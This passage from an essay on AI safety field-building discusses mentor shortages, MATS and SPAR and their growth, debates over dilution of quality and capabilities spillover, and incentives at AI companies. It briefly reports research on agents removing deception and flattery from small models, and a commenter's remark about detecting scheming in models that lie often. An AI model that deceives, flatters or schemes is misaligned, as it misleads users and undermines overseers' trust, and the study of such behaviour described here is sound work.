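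But new organisations also need experienced people. In reply to Kidd, Neel Nanda said he struggled to think of one that had gone well without at least one highly experienced co-founder. If that co-founder leaves a job supervising juniors, the field loses a supervisor, at least for a while, even though the new organisation adds jobs.

Research managers can relieve senior researchers more directly, by keeping projects on track and supporting the people working on them. They are particularly hard to find, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, although they don't need to be great researchers. If one manager frees enough time for four seniors to each take one more junior, the field can supervise four more people. Kairos now plans to hire research managers for SPAR to support its less experienced mentors. It can afford to because Coefficient Giving gave it $50 million for two years of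 work.

Programs have also begun to train generalists. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them* says the field loses the most would-be generalists after they learn about it but before they have work to show a fellowship. SPAR has added a category of generalist projects, which may reduce that loss. For generalists at the next stage, Kairos and Constellation started the Generator Residency in summer 2026. Participants spend three months carrying out projects with experienced advisers. The two organizations had estimated that existing routes led to only five to ten generalists being hired for field-building each year.

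*What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* lists what the first residents did. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in the field, where new managers typically get no training, and began testing a series of workshops for them. Two others organised a three-day event for experienced professionals who wanted to move into AI safety, and several worked as chiefs of staff or recruiters. These are sensible responses to the shortages that employers describe. The organisers hope to place most of the residents who want full-time work within twelve months of the program's end, so it should be clearer by summer 2027 whether these projects lead to jobs. MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders, and has announced a separate residency for experienced people starting in early 2027 (MATS, 2026).

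The shortage therefore strengthens the case for managing researchers or helping experienced people change careers, since both can raise the number of newcomers the field absorbs. The case for recruiting more students is weaker, especially as interest is already rising without much help. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and Kairos says the number of strong applicants also rose, though less quickly.

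Kairos is nevertheless expanding its support for university groups, because it thinks early-career people now become useful much faster. It used to estimate that its most promising participants needed one to three years, and now estimates five to nine months. That group is roughly the top 10% of people in SPAR and the top 30% of the student organisers it supports, so the estimate is a poor guide to the typical recruit.

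### When AI can do a junior's work

The time it takes a newcomer to become useful matters more as AI improves. One reader of Asya Bergal's essay feared that half of new entrants would never catch up with AI systems at research. Kairos's new estimate gives some reason to doubt this for the strongest recruits. So does an observation elsewhere in the same discussion that some university students do useful work within a year. But newcomers usually start with the kind of work that AI is learning fastest.

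The employers in Teichman's interviews already saw this in programming. Senior engineers get far more out of AI agents than juniors do, because they can recognise and correct badly designed code. Juniors often accept what the AI produces, and someone else has to rewrite it later. Over the next two to five years, the employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with good judgement about what to work on.

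Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on work that would suit an Iterator. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery of the user, out of small language models. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and built on one another's results. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

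The contest favoured the agents, which could test and revise their ideas while the researchers could not. Their winning score was also the best of about 150 attempts, which makes it look somewhat better than it was. But two full days of work by all five agents cost $960, at $4 an hour each and not counting the hardware for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. Giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from didn't improve their results.

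People still had to decide which behaviours to study and how to measure success. Choosing what to work on seems harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on part of this by asking them to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for a coin toss. With so few pairs, the model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. The researchers also found the task hard, agreeing with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. The 77% applies only to pairs with a clear gap in scores, judged by researchers who felt confident after discussion.

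If these results hold up, a fellowship that mainly teaches people to run experiments prepares them for work that agents can do at a fraction of the price. Research judgement would be better to teach, but people usually develop it by working closely with someone who has it, and the field is short of such people. Fellows also have good reasons to concentrate on producing results. One MATS mentor observed that a fellow's career benefits most from a project with visible results, even when the mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. For a recent cohort, this mentor looked for people who would be happy to do nothing but think for the whole program.

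## The criticism that growth lowers quality and feeds AI companies

More mentors and jobs would satisfy some critics, but others would object to fast growth even if every trainee found work. Some of them think growth fills the field with people who don't understand the problem, and some think it trains staff for the companies causing it.

### The dispute over "mass movement building"

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd recalls an influential 2022 memo that opposed "mass movement building" in AI safety on the grounds that it would lower the field's quality. University clubs, retreats and workshops about AI risk were multiplying at the time. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes how such outreach could go wrong. Organisers want people to start contributing, so they have less reason to worry about whether their arguments are solid, and many of them are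 not experts in AI safety or machine learning.

Kidd replied for MATS in 2023 with *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*. He addressed the shortage of jobs, the criticism that programs add to AI progress by training people who end up advancing it, and the criticism that they bring in too many people with naive or second-hand views.

On the first charge, he argued that most participants would have gone into AI anyway. The median participant was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics, and only 10% were undergraduates. MATS also tried to deter people who merely wanted an AI career by paying much less than an industry internship, asking applicants hard questions about AI safety, and expecting them to know the material of an introductory course. On the second charge, MATS had participants write a plan one month in, explaining which threat their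 research addressed and how it would help. Staff told them to "download but don't defer" to their mentors' views.

At least one of these barriers seems to have come down since. A participant in the fourth and eighth MATS cohorts remembers having to take an online course in safety fundamentals before the fourth but not the eighth.

### Whether MATS participants are getting better or worse

By 2025, Kidd said he didn't really understand the worry about dilution. He argued that if many weak candidates apply, MATS and ARENA can keep their standards high, forums can moderate more strictly, and funders can cut back as a last resort. Most smart people don't work on AI safety, so new recruits needn't be worse than the people already in the field. Even if they are, he expects a larger field to achieve more in total.

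Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, replied that filtering gets harder as the pool grows. He argued that rejected applicants often think they deserved a place, which gives them a reason to imitate whatever the selectors look for, or even to push the field to get worse at judging people. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower their admission standards and inflate grades. Kidd said he hadn't felt such pressure, and that MATS's bar had risen with every program for four years.

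This astonished Habryka, who thought it obvious that the median participant had been getting worse for several cohorts. He claimed that by the end of the program half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Kidd disagreed, saying that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. Mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had gone up.

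We can't tell from the acceptance rate which of them is right, because it would fall in either case. Suppose a program has 100 places and a test that passes 90% of good applicants and 5% of the rest. If more than 100 people pass, the program picks 100 of them at random.

| Who applies | Acceptance rate | Good applicants who pass | Others who pass | Good share of the cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
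| 100 good, 200 others | 33% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 2,000 more people, none of them good | 4.3% | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| The same, but 10% of the others now pass | 4.3% | 90 | 220 | 29% |
| 2,000 more people, as good as the first 300 | 4.3% | 690 | 77 | 90% |

The third row shows what Habryka fears, that people learn to pass the test. The fourth is closer to Kidd's view, where the program could raise its bar and end up with a better cohort than it started with. The numbers in the table are invented, apart from the two acceptance rates, but the applicant pool has grown fast. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, though the growth rate Kidd gives implies only about a sixfold rise.

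Mentors' ratings are better evidence, since mentors see what people can do over several months. Habryka wanted the ratings broken down by mentor. He suspected that the average had risen because newer mentors mostly wanted skill in machine learning, and MATS had become good at finding it. Kidd basically agreed. More and more mentors care mainly about how well someone carries out research, and less about whether they understand AI safety strategy. Kidd regards this shift as "a feature, not a bug".

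So the two largely agree about what has changed, but disagree about whether safety researchers need to understand the larger problem. Kidd thinks that mentors know what they need and that people can learn strategy on the job. Habryka accepts that people can often learn research judgement that way, but is very pessimistic about recruiting anyone who doesn't care deeply about the risk. MATS has no hold over its alumni, so what they do later depends largely on whom it picks and which motives it encourages. But someone can build excellent software for safety researchers without fearing a catastrophe. Kidd himself expects mentors to start valuing strategic knowledge again as AI takes over the work of Iterators. That could happen soon if AI agents keep beating researchers at designing training methods, and Habryka's preferred recruits would then be the more useful ones.

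The participant who attended the fourth and eighth cohorts partly supports each side. Some people in the eighth cohort had apparently never thought much about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it. The participant guessed that quality had gone down slightly, with fewer very impressive people but also fewer very incompetent ones. A program can raise its average quality and still become less valuable if a few exceptional people do most of the good.

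Keeping standards high at MATS wouldn't protect the earlier stages either. One commenter on Kidd's post argued that newcomers learn a field's ideas from people who joined before them, which stops working when most people around them are also new. Weak recruits in local groups would then hold back the strong ones before they reached a selective program. Another commenter pointed out that banks and trading firms screen huge numbers of ambitious applicants and seem to do fine. But a trading firm soon finds out whether a new hire makes money, while a safety organisation may wait years to learn whether a line of research was useful.

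### Programs whose staff do no research

Habryka thinks MATS's biggest problem is that hardly anyone on its staff is a great researcher or even attempts the work they train others to do. This makes it harder for them to judge where the program should go. Kidd doesn't think organisations like MATS need researchers in charge. MATS relies heavily on its committee of experts to choose mentors.

A third commenter thought this reliance had already done damage, because MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors working on what the commenter considered the real problems and replaced them with people working on easier ones. Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors, that both did important research, and that the decision had been difficult. The commenter later called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had encountered, but still didn't accept deferring to a committee as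 an excuse. If a field-builder chooses the wrong problem, many people may end up working on it. Someone with research experience has a better chance of noticing the mistake, although the experts on the committee have plenty of experience and the commenter still thinks they chose wrongly.

### Trainees who go into capabilities work

Some trainees end up in capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer. One commenter on Kidd's post had helped recruit people for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at workshops from 2018 to 2020. The recruiter's clearest effect was on a participant who arrived uninterested in AI safety and left determined to work on it. A few months later, the participant quit an unrelated job and joined OpenAI to work on capabilities. The recruiter still guesses that the workshops did more good than harm, but a recruiter can redirect someone's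 career in a short conversation without knowing the person well enough to predict what they will do.

Estimates of how many MATS alumni go on to work on capabilities vary. In the program's 2024 alumni survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) did. Kidd later estimated that about 2% of alumni worked on capabilities at the leading AI companies. But more recent career data from MATS, mentioned in the discussion of Asya Bergal's essay, show eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. If 80% work on safety, that would mean 10% work on capabilities. This higher figure may include jobs outside the leading companies.

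A reader of Bergal's essay argued that even a far worse record would be acceptable. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 to each:

10,000 : 1,000 = 10 : 1

10,500 : 1,500 = 7 : 1

This is an improvement only if the ratio matters more than the absolute pace of AI. Suppose that dangerous AI will arrive after another 100,000 researcher-years of capabilities work.

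| Where 1,000 trainees go | Years until dangerous AI | Safety researcher-years by then |
|---|---|---|
| There is no program | 10.0 | 10,000 |
| Half to safety, half to capabilities | 9.5 | 14,300 |
| Eight to safety for each one to capabilities | 9.9 | 18,700 |

The program helps a lot in both cases if safety depends on the total amount of research. But if safety depends on passing laws, reaching international agreements or doing research where each step builds on the last, the program has used up six months of scarce time, or about six weeks at MATS's ratio. The example probably overstates this loss, since AI progress also depends on computing power.

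Kidd's 2023 reply leans towards the first view. MATS wanted to get as many people working on safety in parallel as it could sensibly support, and he thought slower, more careful growth would make sense if there were more time. He valued one additional safety researcher as highly as five to ten capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy problems left and most capabilities researchers worked on things like image generation that hardly mattered. A more recent comment from MATS's side puts the number at about 100, while allowing that 10 "isn't crazy". These are guesses, and trainees who join a leading AI company are unlikely to be typical capabilities researchers.

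### Safety jobs inside AI companies

The definition of safety work matters more than the number of alumni who openly work on capabilities. By Kidd's estimate, 22% of all MATS alumni do safety work at for-profit companies. He includes them in the roughly 80% who work on AI safety, compared with 2% who work on capabilities, a ratio of 40 to 1. A critic who counted all of them as capabilities workers would get 58% and 24%, or 2.4 to 1, but some of these companies only do safety work, so that count would overstate the capabilities share.

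Habryka thinks safety researchers at the leading companies have come under pressure to understate the risks, and that this has set back public understanding enormously. He also saw little sign in 2025 that their work had made a difference, since he considered Kimi K2, a Chinese model, about as well aligned as Anthropic's models. Some critics add that making today's models behave well mostly helps companies sell them, and that this work may not carry over to systems much smarter than people. On this view, donors to AI safety are paying to recruit staff for some of the richest companies in the world.

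Kidd disagrees. He thinks Anthropic's safety work has some value and wants more people to do it, because he wants companies to lose as little performance as possible when they make AI safe. Another commenter argued that real scheming would be easier to detect if models lied less, since current models lie so often that one more lie is only weak evidence of scheming.

There is some evidence for the pressure Habryka describes. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people took on. This is a reason to doubt what company researchers publish about risk, but it doesn't show that their technical work is useless.

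### Whether field-building created the AI companies

In the broadest version of this criticism, one reader of Bergal's essay argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to get people working on existential risk. The reader thought that if those efforts are blamed for the three companies, field-building has probably done much more harm than good so far.

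Bergal replied that anyone who counts the companies must also count the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk. She doesn't believe the early efforts sped up AI enough to lose the world much useful time. She thinks that without them, society would be facing the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare. She also expects any future effect on the pace of AI to be much smaller, because the industry now attracts huge amounts of money and talent without help from people worried about safety. She acknowledges other harms, such as misrepresenting important ideas or giving power to people who misuse it. Her example is Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

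Habryka agreed with counting the benefits as broadly as the costs. People trying to make sense of AI now turn to a community that has long worried about it publicly, and he thinks this benefit may outweigh the harm from speeding up AI. But he finds it "pretty plausible" that the total effect has been negative, and he objects to assessing all the programs together. He thinks some are predictably very good and others predictably very bad, and that the bad ones undo what the good ones achieved.

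Bergal's point about the future is more useful to someone choosing a career today. Even if the early recruiters helped start the race, another beginners' course will hardly affect its pace, though a program that supplies the companies with exceptional researchers might. So it matters what programs train people to do.

### What fellowships teach, and Habryka's test

Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), treats each project on offer as a bet on what the next researchers should work on. Garg tagged the public project lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by theme. One theme was mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. A participant in MATS's fifth cohort estimated that it accounted for a third to a half of all projects. MATS then moved away from it, and the participant thought the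 field would be worse off if MATS had kept sending strong engineers into the area without teaching them to judge how useful it was.

According to Transformer, researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to the subject tend to reinvent existing methods because they pay little attention to mainstream academic venues. In 2024, two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, gave an unflattering explanation for the subject's popularity: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

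The range of topics has since widened. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists seven tracks for winter 2027, including governance, biosecurity, security and technical research. *SPAR Spring 2026* advertised more than 130 projects, including biosecurity projects for the first time, with mentors from Google DeepMind, RAND and elsewhere. But the topic people study is a poor predictor of where they end up working. Someone who learns to run experiments on language models can use the same skills to make them safer or more capable, and AI companies pay well for both.

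Habryka judges programs by where they send people. He thinks a program is probably harmful if it mostly moves people into places that will reward them for building more powerful AI or for becoming more powerful themselves. It is probably good if it puts them where their main incentive is to be accurate and help others understand what is happening. He calls this the best short version of his test and doesn't claim that it settles every case.

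A field-builder could apply the test by finding out who employs a program's alumni and what those employers reward. A fellowship that places people with independent evaluators would do well, unlike a bootcamp whose best graduates join product teams at AI companies. MATS is harder to judge, because a substantial minority of its alumni work at for-profit companies. Non-profits have their own incentives too. One commenter on Kidd's post argued that anyone who wants to grow a lot has to rely mostly on Coefficient Giving, whose outlook the commenter considered close to Anthropic's.
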